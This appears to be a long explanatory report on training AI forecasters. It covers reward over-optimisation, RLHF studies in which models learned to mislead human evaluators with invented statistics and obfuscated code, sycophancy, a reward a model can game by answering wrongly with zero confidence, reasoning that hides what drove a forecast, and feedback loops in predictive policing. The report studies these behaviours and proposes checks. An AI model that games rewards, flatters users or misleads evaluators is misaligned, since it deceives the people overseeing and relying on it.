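In this example, choosing from 10 answers produces 72% of the greatest possible gain, and choosing from 100 produces 94%. Approval is therefore useful in moderation. The gain disappears only at 200 billion answers, far more than anyone would generate. But reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used for GPT-4o, can move a model much further from its starting point. Its curve has a different formula, $R = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$, and it also rises and then falls.

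Random errors in the reward model can't fully explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and vary as much as the true quality of the answers. An answer that scores two points above average is then, on average, only one point better, because the other point is luck. So the true reward would still rise with the score. Gao and colleagues think it falls instead because strong selection favours answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, and a feature such as length may no longer indicate quality in those answers.

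Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports similar over-optimisation with these methods, so removing the reward model does not solve the problem.

### When people approve of wrong answers

Gao and colleagues treated the large model's preferences as the truth, so their experiment could not show what happens when people prefer a wrong answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with human evaluators. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a long text or ten minutes to check a program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong work as correct.

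| Task | Source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text | People's ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a text | Votes on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the share of all work that evaluators approved was 6 to 14 percentage points higher, but the share that was correct barely changed. In the first row, the evaluators' overall error rate reached 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two possible answers.

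The trained models cited invented statistics, quoted selectively and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could still pass the tests that evaluators wrote. On the questions about a text, evaluators accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence, though Wen and colleagues call their confidence results preliminary.

The programming result is less direct evidence about approval because the reward came from tests chosen to imitate how people check code. The models were also small, with about 7 billion weights. But when the researchers rewarded correct work instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests the faulty reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

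*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern. After training on feedback, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating. But in a test called Marketplace, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and true but misleading statements. Vague wording would be a particular problem in forecasts, because a briefing that says a port "could face disruption" may satisfy its readers even though no outcome can prove it wrong.

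### How much of the blame belongs to approval

People often like being agreed with, so training a model on their approval could make it more sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did, and that users trusted sycophantic models more.

Two more recent studies suggest that this explains only part of the problem. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that people in three collections of human comparisons preferred the more agreeable of two answers more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. Much of this preference was reasonable, because the user was right.

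Who rates the answers, and what instructions they get, may matter a great deal. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking for such differences before training, and rebalancing the data.

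*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The models had already learned most of their sycophancy from ordinary text and examples of good answers. Preference training reduced how often SmolLM3 abandoned correct answers under pressure, from 53.4% to 48.0%.

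These results don't rule out OpenAI's explanation, because the open models learned from published comparison datasets rather than ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI was changing a model that had already been through several rounds of training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, offer a theory that fits both cases. Training on a reward makes higher-scoring answers more probable, so it amplifies sycophancy if agreeing with a false belief tends to earn a higher reward than correcting it.

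In the simplest case, all agreeing answers earn $g$ points more than all corrections. If the starting model agrees with a false belief with probability $p$, and $b$ is the strength of training, the trained model agrees with probability

$$\frac{p\,e^{bg}}{p\,e^{bg} + 1 - p}.$$

With $bg = 1$, a model that agreed 20% of the time will agree 40% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time will agree only 2.7% of the time. Doubling the strength of training raises the 40% to 65%. Training on approval can therefore do much more damage to a model that already fails to correct the user fairly often. Earlier stages of training may create the tendency to agree, and a reward that favours agreement then strengthens it.

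Corrections might score higher on average than flattering answers, while a few exceptionally flattering answers score highest of all. Mild training would then reduce sycophancy, but strong training could increase it. Developers should therefore look at the highest-scoring answers as well as the averages.

Sycophancy can also increase after training. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the model more sycophantic, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a user's profile directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 points on average across 14 models. A ministry that stores its reviewers' opinions in a model's memory could therefore make the model more sycophantic without training it.

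### More ratings, and newer ones

Collecting more feedback helps, but with sharply diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the 2022 experiment with newer models, including a 70-billion-weight model standing in for people. The number of comparisons, $M$, ranged from 600 to 300,000. The highest true reward that selection could reach rose in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. If it were proportional to that quantity, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. The pattern held when a third of the labels were wrong.

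Their theory also implies that developers with fewer ratings should keep the model closer to its starting point. Training as hard on 600 comparisons as on 300,000 could push the model past the peak.

Developers can also collect new ratings after each round of training, so that the reward model learns to score the kinds of answer the latest version produces. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round but did not disappear, and for most methods the gains became small after the third round. Keeping the ratings from all earlier rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones.

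This experiment is the closest of these to a review loop, but a fixed model again supplied the ratings. New ratings helped the reward model predict the fixed model's preferences, but they would not correct a mistaken preference. If human reviewers consistently approve of persuasive but wrong forecasts, more rounds could train the reward model to predict that mistaken approval more accurately.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia propose changing the reward instead. They calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that prevents training from making a model more sycophantic. But they define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief, and nobody can yet say whether a reviewer's belief about next month's port closures is false.

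### If a ministry trained on its reviewers' ratings

None of these studies trained a forecasting system on experts' approval, so applying their results to forecasts is an inference. It is plausible because forecast reviewers also have to judge work before they can know whether it is right. Port experts may be better at spotting an invented statistic about ports than Wen and colleagues' evaluators were at checking an unfamiliar text. But an expert who approves forecasts that match her own view could train the model to repeat her mistakes.

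Such feedback is still useful. Human ratings have helped developers make models follow instructions better, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The ministry's reviewers could teach a model to state dates, cite sources and define what counts as a closure, because they can check these things immediately. Their approval is much weaker evidence that the probability itself is accurate.

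A single ministry might also have too few ratings. In the 2022 experiment, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. Ten reviewers who each compared four pairs of drafts a week would need about a year to reach that number. Newer models may need fewer, but for most corrections, editing the prompt would be quicker.

If the ministry did train a model, it could test the new version by giving other experts a sample of drafts from both the old and new versions, without saying which is which, and a full day to check the sources. It should not repeat OpenAI's A/B test by asking the same reviewers whether they like the new version. If the usual reviewers' approval rises but the other experts find as many errors or more, the ministry should keep the old version. Scores on resolved questions would be a further check that does not depend on anyone's approval.

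The ministry should also decide in advance what happens when a reviewer says the new version seems wrong but can't explain why. OpenAI's testers were in that position, and the company had no rule that let their doubts stop a release. Because the ministry's system produces scenarios for 2050, it could delay the release for a week with little harm while someone compares the old and new answers to the questions that bothered the reviewer.

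## Training a forecaster on what actually happened

Developers can also train a forecasting model on outcomes instead of approval. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small model with 14 billion weights. They used 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket that had already resolved, so they could replay the past without waiting for events. Each question went through the same loop:

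1. The researchers picked a random date while the question was open, and gave the model the question and news headlines from before that date.
2. The model wrote several answers, each with its reasoning and a probability $p$.
3. Each answer earned a reward of $-(p - o)^2$, the negative of its Brier score. An answer without a readable probability earned −1, the worst possible reward.
4. Training changed the weights so that answers with higher rewards than expected became more likely, and the others less likely.

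The researchers trained the model on the questions in chronological order. They used each question only once, because the model would start to memorize the outcomes on a second pass. In a further run, they added about 100,000 software-generated questions. They tested the trained models on 1,265 Polymarket questions with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved.

### Why the reward has to be a proper score

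Suppose a port has a 70% chance of closing. A developer could give the model a point whenever its forecast is on the right side of 50%, but forecasts of 60% and 100% would then both earn 0.7 points on average, so the model would have no incentive to distinguish between them. The developer could instead award points equal to the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of $p$ would then earn $0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$, or $0.3 + 0.4p$, on average, which is highest when $p$ is 1. The Brier score is proper, meaning that its average penalty is lowest when the forecast matches the true probability, in this case 70%.

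| Forecast | Points for the right side | Points equal to the probability of what happened | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A model that can answer only "yes" or "no" has the same incentive to be certain. If an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model earns a point for each correct answer, always saying "yes" earns 0.70 points on average, while saying "yes" 70% of the time earns 0.58. Developers often use this kind of reward for mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong.

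### How a sound reward can still produce extreme forecasts

Turtel and colleagues used the Brier reward, but their first training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), still made the model extremely overconfident. GRPO, which is common in mathematics, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. The division keeps updates similar in size from one question to the next.

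The problem appears in a group of two forecasts, 60% and 80%, for the port with a 70% chance of closing. They are equally far from the true probability, so training should favour neither.

| Outcome | Chance | Reward for 60% | Reward for 80% | 80% forecast compared with the average | After division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port closes | 70% | −0.16 | −0.04 | +0.06 | +1 |
| Port stays open | 30% | −0.36 | −0.64 | −0.14 | −1 |

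Without the division, the 80% forecast gains $0.7 \times 0.06 - 0.3 \times 0.14 = 0$ on average. With it, the forecast gains $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$, and training pushes the model's forecasts upwards. This happens because each larger loss now counts only as much as each smaller gain, and the gains are more frequent. In a group of two, the division keeps only the information about which forecast was nearer to the outcome and discards the rest of the Brier score.

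Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive the general effect for large groups. If $q$ is the true chance given the model's evidence, the division makes training aim for approximately

$$\tilde{q} = \frac{q/\sigma_1}{q/\sigma_1 + (1-q)/\sigma_0},$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the standard deviation of the rewards if the event happens and $\sigma_0$ the standard deviation if it doesn't. With the figures in the table, the target is 84%. Once the model's forecasts cluster around 84%, the same calculation gives 93%, and the target keeps moving towards certainty. For questions with more than two possible outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another.

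In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested the effect on 10,000 simulated questions whose true probabilities they had set. They used a logarithmic reward, which is also a proper score. Standard GRPO drove the forecasts to the highest or lowest probability available. Removing the division cut the *calibration error*, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, from 0.239 to 0.002. When they trained Qwen3-4B on real laboratory results to predict whether altering one gene would strongly affect a cell, the same change cut the error from 0.292 to 0.036.

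In both tests, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50% hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that share would have missed the problem.

In the Polymarket experiment, the model trained with standard GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. In one answer it wrote, "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1." Such confidence can be justified, since some events are nearly certain, but the model also gave zero probability to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference, which was unlikely but clearly possible.

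Removing the division reduced the share of extreme forecasts to 7.9%, but some answers now switched between English and Chinese or broke off mid-sentence. Turtel and colleagues report that large, noisy datasets can lead a model to produce gibberish, especially when the reward doesn't distinguish valid forecasts from invalid ones. The Brier reward depends only on the final number, so nonsense that happens to end in an accurate forecast scores as well as a careful analysis that reaches the same number. Training could also collapse altogether.

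The researchers therefore deducted reward for gibberish, misplaced foreign-language text and missing explanations, limited the length of answers, and set a rule for stopping training early. With these measures in place on the larger dataset, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme, and gibberish was rarer but still appeared. They also tried ReMax, a method that subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

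### Accuracy, calibration and simulated profit

The table shows results on the 1,265 test questions. Unreadable answers counted as 50% forecasts. The ReMax figures come from combining seven forecasts per question.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original 14-billion-weight model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
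| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training and combining forecasts closed about 39% of the gap between the original model and the market. The ReMax system beat o1, a much larger model, by a statistically significant margin, but some of that lead may come from combining seven forecasts, since the paper describes no such step for o1. GRPO without the division scored almost as well as ReMax, but its lead over o1 was not statistically significant. The result is evidence that training on outcomes improves a small model, but it is weaker evidence that such a model can compete with the best forecasters of 2026, because o1 dates from 2024.

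To estimate what the forecasts were worth, the researchers simulated buying one share on every question, which would pay \$1 if the chosen side won. They bought "yes" if the model's probability was above the market price and "no" otherwise, adding a cent to each price for costs. The ReMax system made a profit of \$52 on \$433 of bets, a return of 12%. The version of GRPO without the division made \$54 on \$428, and o1 made \$39.

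A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still make money this way, because a bet depends only on which side of the price the forecast falls. Nearly all of the ReMax system's profit came from questions the market priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When the market was confident, betting against it was no better than chance.

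If the market prices were correct and the bets independent, luck would typically move the total by about \$14. A profit of \$52 is therefore unlikely to be pure chance, though many Polymarket questions concern the same events, which makes a large lucky profit more likely. Luck could much more easily explain the \$13 lead over o1. Even the untrained model made a profit, which is a reason for caution about the simulation. It assumed that a buyer could always trade close to the last quoted price, which may not be true in a thinly traded market.

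### Newer models and different rewards

The approach has since worked with larger models. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on resolved events. Its Brier score improved by 27% and its calibration error halved. It also outperformed Qwen3-235B, from the same family but with seven times as many weights, on Metaculus questions and on questions the researchers had constructed.

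Proper scores differ in how heavily they penalize mistakes. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 10% chance and another gave it 1%. Their Brier penalties are 0.81 and 0.98, while their logarithmic penalties are 2.3 and 4.6. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues tested whether such differences matter in training in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026). They trained GPT-OSS-120B with five different rewards on 7,076 questions drawn from the news, then tested it on 965 others. The questions were about events 7 to 90 days ahead, on subjects from geopolitics to sport.

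| Reward in training | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8), most weight on low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8), most weight near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 |

Since 28.5% of the test events happened, a forecaster who gave 28.5% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.204. Training with the Brier reward more than doubled the model's lead over that forecaster. The Beta(8,8) reward also improved the Brier score but left most of the calibration error. This fits the reward's design, because its value changes little from one extreme forecast to another.

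The choice between the Brier and logarithmic rewards is harder. The researchers estimate that the Brier reward helped the model use more of the relevant information, while the logarithmic reward made its forecasts less erratic. A ministry that asks for a single forecast may prefer the model trained with the logarithmic reward, but one that averages several forecasts can remove much of the random variation anyway. Most of the comparison is based on one training run per reward. When the researchers repeated the Brier and logarithmic runs, the small differences in overall score varied from run to run, but the difference in the type of error remained.

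Most of the researchers on these three studies work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software generated many of the questions, so results from other groups are useful. Ye and colleagues, from Georgia Tech and Amazon, trained GLM-4.5-Air to search a news archive as well as estimate probabilities. They also had it forecast the same event at several dates and scored all of those forecasts against the event's outcome, so 1,028 events provided 3,965 training tasks.

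On a test set from March to May 2026, the Brier score fell from 0.731 before training to 0.626 after. This version of the score adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so it isn't comparable with the earlier figures. Giving every outcome an equal chance would have scored 0.771, only slightly worse than the untrained model. The trained model picked the right outcome 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. On FutureX, a separate set of questions, the Brier score fell from 0.612 to 0.528.

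Ye and colleagues divide a forecaster's shortfall into an *information gap*, caused by evidence it failed to find, and a *reporting gap*, caused by giving a probability that doesn't match the evidence it did find. Their tests suggest that training reduced both. Training on several dates for the same question also worked better than training on one. A model can learn from the extra dates how to respond to new evidence, but because they all share one outcome, they don't add information about how often ports close.

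### Confidence in mathematics

Research on mathematics and question answering helps to explain overconfidence, but those tasks differ from forecasting because the model has to produce an answer and say how confident it is in it. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with standard GRPO and a reward for correct answers. The model's average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became more overconfident even though it solved more problems.

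Adding a penalty for poor calibration to the same reward reduced overconfidence but also reduced accuracy. Ma and colleagues instead rewarded the two parts of each answer separately, the reasoning for reaching a correct answer and the stated confidence for matching how often the model was right. Across five sets of mathematics problems, their model had a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the original model, and was as accurate as a model trained with standard GRPO.

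The confidence reward uses information that forecasters don't have. If a model solves a problem in five attempts out of eight, 62.5% is a reasonable estimate of its chance of success. But eight forecasts of one port closure all have the same outcome, so we can't use them to work out that the chance of closure was 70%. Separating the rewards might still help a forecaster, but the tests covered only mathematics and code.

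A calibration reward can also encourage a model to give wrong answers. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained small models on mathematics and questions about texts. When Qwen 2.5 3B was trained with only a Brier reward for its confidence, its accuracy fell to almost zero. Under that reward, a model can get the highest possible score by giving a wrong answer, such as "Unknown", with 0% confidence.

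An extra point for each correct answer prevents deliberately wrong answers only if the Brier penalty isn't too heavy. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly and says so. With a penalty of weight $k$, its expected reward is $0.4 - 0.24k$, which is 0.16 when $k$ is 1 and −0.08 when $k$ is 2. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero, so it beats an honest attempt when $k$ is 2. On the hardest questions about texts with missing sources, Qwen 2.5 3B was right 20.3% of the time with the lighter penalty and 9.6% with the heavier one.

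A model can't use this trick on a yes-or-no forecast, because someone else chose the event and the model can't affect the outcome. It could use it on an open question such as "Which port will close next?"

### What the stated probability and reasoning leave out

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) examines open forecasting questions of this kind. Its main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, had been trained with reinforcement learning to improve its forecasts. The model was right about 37% of the time but stated an average confidence of around 50%. When it stated about 93% confidence, it was right only 70% of the time.

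The researchers trained a *probe*, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether an answer will turn out to be correct. The probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. Probes also worked on two general models without changing the models' weights. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's error was 0.054, compared with 0.287 for the stated probabilities.

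The probe was no better than the stated probabilities at ranking Eternis-Forecaster's correct answers above its wrong ones, but the probe's estimates were better calibrated. The researchers had fitted the probe to outcomes and left the stated probabilities uncorrected, so a simple correction to those probabilities might have produced much of the same gain. In a separate mathematics test, they corrected the stated confidence of a model trained with Ma and colleagues' method, and its calibration error was then 0.125, slightly lower than the probe's 0.143.

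The written reasoning did not always show what had influenced the forecast. The researchers removed one news article at a time and ran the model again. In 460 cases the probability moved by more than five points, but in 107 of these (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. When they inserted a misleading article, the model usually accepted it and nearly always cited it. A reviewer reading the reasoning would therefore have a good chance of spotting a false source, but could easily miss the influence of a real one.

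The team also made a larger version of the model answer without reasoning first. On 67% of the test questions, its answer matched the one it gave most often after reasoning, with almost the same confidence. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. The reasoning a reviewer reads from this model therefore mostly supports an answer that was already likely before the reasoning began.

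### The limits of outcome feedback

A question with a 90-day horizon can take up to three months to produce a reward, and by then the developer may have moved to a newer model. Training on old questions avoids the wait, but the events must have happened after the model's training data ended, or the model may remember the outcomes. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, point out that this restriction greatly limits the usable data. They propose adding events that the model recalls poorly and invented alternatives to real events. They also recommend collecting more questions from prediction markets, public statistics and the news.

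A single outcome is also weak evidence of whether a forecast gave the right probability. Suppose the true chance of each port closure is 60%, and one model always says 60% while another says 70%. The better model's expected Brier score is lower by 0.01, but the difference in scores on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.1. The ministry would need about 380 independent questions for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. The same noise affects training, so a few dozen port closures aren't enough to train a model to distinguish 60% from 70%.

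A model can also earn a reward for bad reasoning. Suppose one answer gives a 95% chance that a port will close because its pilots will strike, and another gives 60% because the pilots might strike or settle. The pilots settle, but a storm closes the port. Training favours the first answer, including its mistaken argument about the strike. Over thousands of questions these coincidences should partly cancel out, but training on a small set may teach the model to produce explanations that happened to precede the right outcome. Lee and colleagues note that a model can earn rewards without sound reasoning more easily in forecasting than in other tasks. They suggest extra rewards, including for answers to smaller questions along the way.

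A scenario for 2050 has no outcome to train on yet, and the outcomes of questions about the next 90 days are only a substitute.

### Where experts are still needed

Software can write 100,000 questions, but port experts know which would be useful. The experts can also increase the number of outcomes available for training. If the ministry asks every month whether each of 30 ports will close for at least three days, it will have 360 resolved questions after a year. These will provide less information than 360 independent questions, because a single storm can close several ports.

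Experts can check how each question resolved, which matters most for rare events. Suppose the ministry's records give the wrong outcome for 5% of questions, at random. For an event with a true chance of 70%, a model trained on those records earns the most by forecasting 68%, a small error. For an event with a true chance of 2%, the best forecast becomes

$$0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.98 \times 0.05 = 0.068.$$

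The model would learn to more than triple its estimate of the risk. In their comparison of rewards, Turtel and colleagues excluded questions without a clear outcome and used a separate resolver without access to the forecasts. The ministry's experts should also decide outcomes without seeing the model's forecasts.

The ministry could choose the reward using its experts' knowledge of how much harm different mistakes do. If it prepares for a closure whenever the risk is above 20%, the difference between 10% and 30% matters more than the difference between 60% and 80%. A reward like Beta(2,8) reflects this, though nobody has tested whether it leads to fewer missed closures.

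Experts can also judge the reasoning by checking its facts and whether its conclusion follows. If their ratings became part of the reward, the model could learn to write persuasive explanations, as it can when developers train it on approval. The ministry can keep the ratings out of training and use them to decide which forecasts to investigate. A reviewer who doubts that a union statement supports a forecast of 80% can remove the statement and run the model several more times, as Sarfati and colleagues did with news articles. If the forecast stays near 80%, the statement probably had little influence on it, even if it is prominent in the explanation.

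## Loops that feed on their own forecasts, and how to test for drift

Training on outcomes assumes that someone records what happened regardless of the forecast. Suppose the transport ministry's system looks for trouble mainly at ports where it found trouble before. It will find more there, and the next round of training will reinforce the forecast that those ports are risky. Researchers have studied this kind of loop most closely in *predictive policing*. Software forecasts where crimes will occur, police patrol those places, and the crimes they record become data for the next forecast.

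PredPol, founded in 2012, was one of the first companies to sell crime-forecasting software in the United States. Its method comes from earthquake research, where each tremor temporarily raises the chance of aftershocks nearby. In PredPol's version, each recorded crime temporarily raises the forecast for its area.

### Patrols drawn from an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the loop with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for every crime on record in A and a black ball for every one in B. Each day goes as follows:

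1. The police draw a ball at random, and its colour decides which area the officer patrols. The ball then goes back.
2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to that area's crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, the police add another ball of the same colour.

Crimes are recorded only in the area being patrolled. Suppose both areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the first recorded crime is in A, the chance of patrolling A rises from 50% to 67%, and a second recorded crime there raises it to 75%. The chance that the first nine recorded crimes all come from one area is 20%, compared with 0.4% if the officer chose where to patrol by tossing a coin.

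Each area's share of patrols eventually settles at a level that depends on early luck. Starting from one ball of each colour, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so there is a 40% chance that one area ends up with more than 80% of the patrols. A longer starting record reduces the effect of luck but preserves any imbalance it contains. With 609 old crimes on record in one area and 379 in the other, about 62% of patrols would go to the first area indefinitely, even if crime there were now no higher. Equal crime rates don't always lead to heavy concentration, but the system cannot detect that the rates are equal.

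If the rates differ at all, the area with more crime eventually gets every patrol. In Ensign and colleagues' example, the rates are 10% and 11%, so a fair division of patrols would be about 48% to 52%. Getting from there to every patrol can take a very long time. In an urn that starts with 100 balls of each colour and grows at the expected rate, the higher-crime area's share reaches 60% after about 14,000 recorded crimes and 90% only after trillions. Patrols concentrate faster when the difference in crime is larger.

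The correction is to discard records from places the police visit often. If 90% of patrols go to A, the police ignore 90% of the crimes that patrols find there and 10% of those they find in B. Write $p$ for A's share of patrols, and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ for the crime rates. The chances of adding a ball for A and for B are then

$$p\,\lambda_A\,(1-p) \quad\text{and}\quad (1-p)\,\lambda_B\,p.$$

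Both contain $p(1-p)$, so their ratio equals the ratio of the crime rates, and the urn's contents move towards the true proportions. However, with a 90–10 split and equal crime rates, the police would keep only 18% of their records. Ensign and colleagues note that giving less weight to records from areas patrolled more often serves the same purpose.

The researchers tested the correction with crime records from Oakland, California, and survey-based estimates of drug use. The table shows the share of patrols sent to the area with the most records when police divide their time between that area and one other. The figures for mixed records follow from the researchers' formula.

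| | Compared with the second-highest area | Compared with a random area |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes on record at the start | 609 and 379 | 609 and 7 |
| Share that would match drug use | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| Using only crimes that patrols find | 100% | 100% |
| Giving half the weight to residents' reports | 60% | 66% |
| With the correction | about 57% | about 61% |

Residents' reports help a great deal because they don't depend on where the police go. But the model assumes that residents everywhere report crime at the true rate, so the correction may not work if people in one area rarely call the police.

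The researchers also simulated a year of PredPol's published method 300 times. Without the correction, its forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not settle on the right shares. With the correction, they stayed around the right shares but were still noisy.

The ministry's simplest safeguard is to count searches as well as signals. If the system finds 18 signals in 90 searches about one port and 2 in 10 searches about another, both ports produce one signal for every five searches. Counting only the signals would make the first port look nine times as troubled.

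### Evidence from real patrols

An urn model shows that a loop can arise under its assumptions, but not that one has arisen in a particular city. The main field test was a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol, each 500 feet square, without knowing whether software or a human analyst had chosen them. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of the people arrested between days when the software chose the boxes and days when an analyst did. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the software's boxes as inside the analysts', but no more per crime.

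The software in the trial forecast burglaries and car crime, which victims mostly report themselves, so it lacked the main feature of the urn model. Brantingham and colleagues warn that the result might not hold for software that used arrests or crimes that police can choose whether to pursue. The trial also compared days, and did not track where patrols became concentrated after long use. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* adds that several researchers who wrote a 2015 paper on the software's field trials had a financial stake in PredPol.

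Patrols may also change the amount of crime, which the urn model leaves out. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied this effect in an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019, its police added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used to choose boxes. The software kept calculating boxes the old way without sending them to officers, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without the instruction to patrol.

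Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 boxes. Weaker evidence suggested that they increased recorded traffic incidents. Disparities in arrests between Black and white people widened, partly because arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell.

Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes the software counts. If patrols deter burglary, the area they visit records fewer burglaries and its forecast falls, which limits the loop. If patrols uncover traffic offences, the area's record grows, and software that counted those offences would send still more patrols there, though this jurisdiction's software did not count them.

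Older methods can produce loops too. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing Systems*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared PredPol's method with ordinary hot-spot maps, which show where past crime was densest. They simulated 300 days in Baltimore under eight combinations of police numbers, crime types and reporting. Both methods amplified bias. PredPol's method was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster, and in some settings it favoured sending patrols to White neighbourhoods.

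The ranking also changed over time. On the first day, PredPol's method detected the largest share of crime in half of the settings. By the last day, a hot-spot map based on a long crime history did best in six of the eight. A buyer who tested the systems only at the start could have made the wrong choice. But Semsar and colleagues took the crimes from historical records, so patrols in their simulation could not prevent any. The self-limiting effect that Jabri measured therefore could not appear.

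### When the forecast changes the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions *performative* when they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower may default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose the ministry publishes a forecast of how many ships will avoid a port during a dispute. Ten will stay away in any case, and one more stays away for every two that the ministry forecasts, because shipping companies read the forecast. If $f$ is the forecast, the outcome is

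$$10 + \tfrac{1}{2}f.$$

The ministry starts with a forecast of zero, and 10 ships stay away. It retrains the model and forecasts 10, so 15 stay away. It then forecasts 15, and an average of 17.5 stay away. The forecasts settle at 20, which matches the number that stay away.

| Change in the outcome for each extra ship forecast | Forecasts after each retraining | Result |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Settles at 20 |
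| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | Settles at about 6.7 |
| −1 | 10, 0, 10, 0 | Alternates |
| +1 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | Keeps growing |
| +1.5 | 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25 | Grows faster and faster |

Retraining settles only if the forecast's effect is less than one for one. Each round then leaves a smaller gap than the last. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this rule. If $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, retraining is certain to settle when

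$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

where $\gamma$ describes how sharply the penalty for error curves and $\beta$ how quickly its slope can change. For squared error in the shipping example, the two are equal and the limit is one. The theorem also requires the penalty to be smooth and to curve everywhere. Without either property, retraining can fail to settle even when the forecast has little effect.

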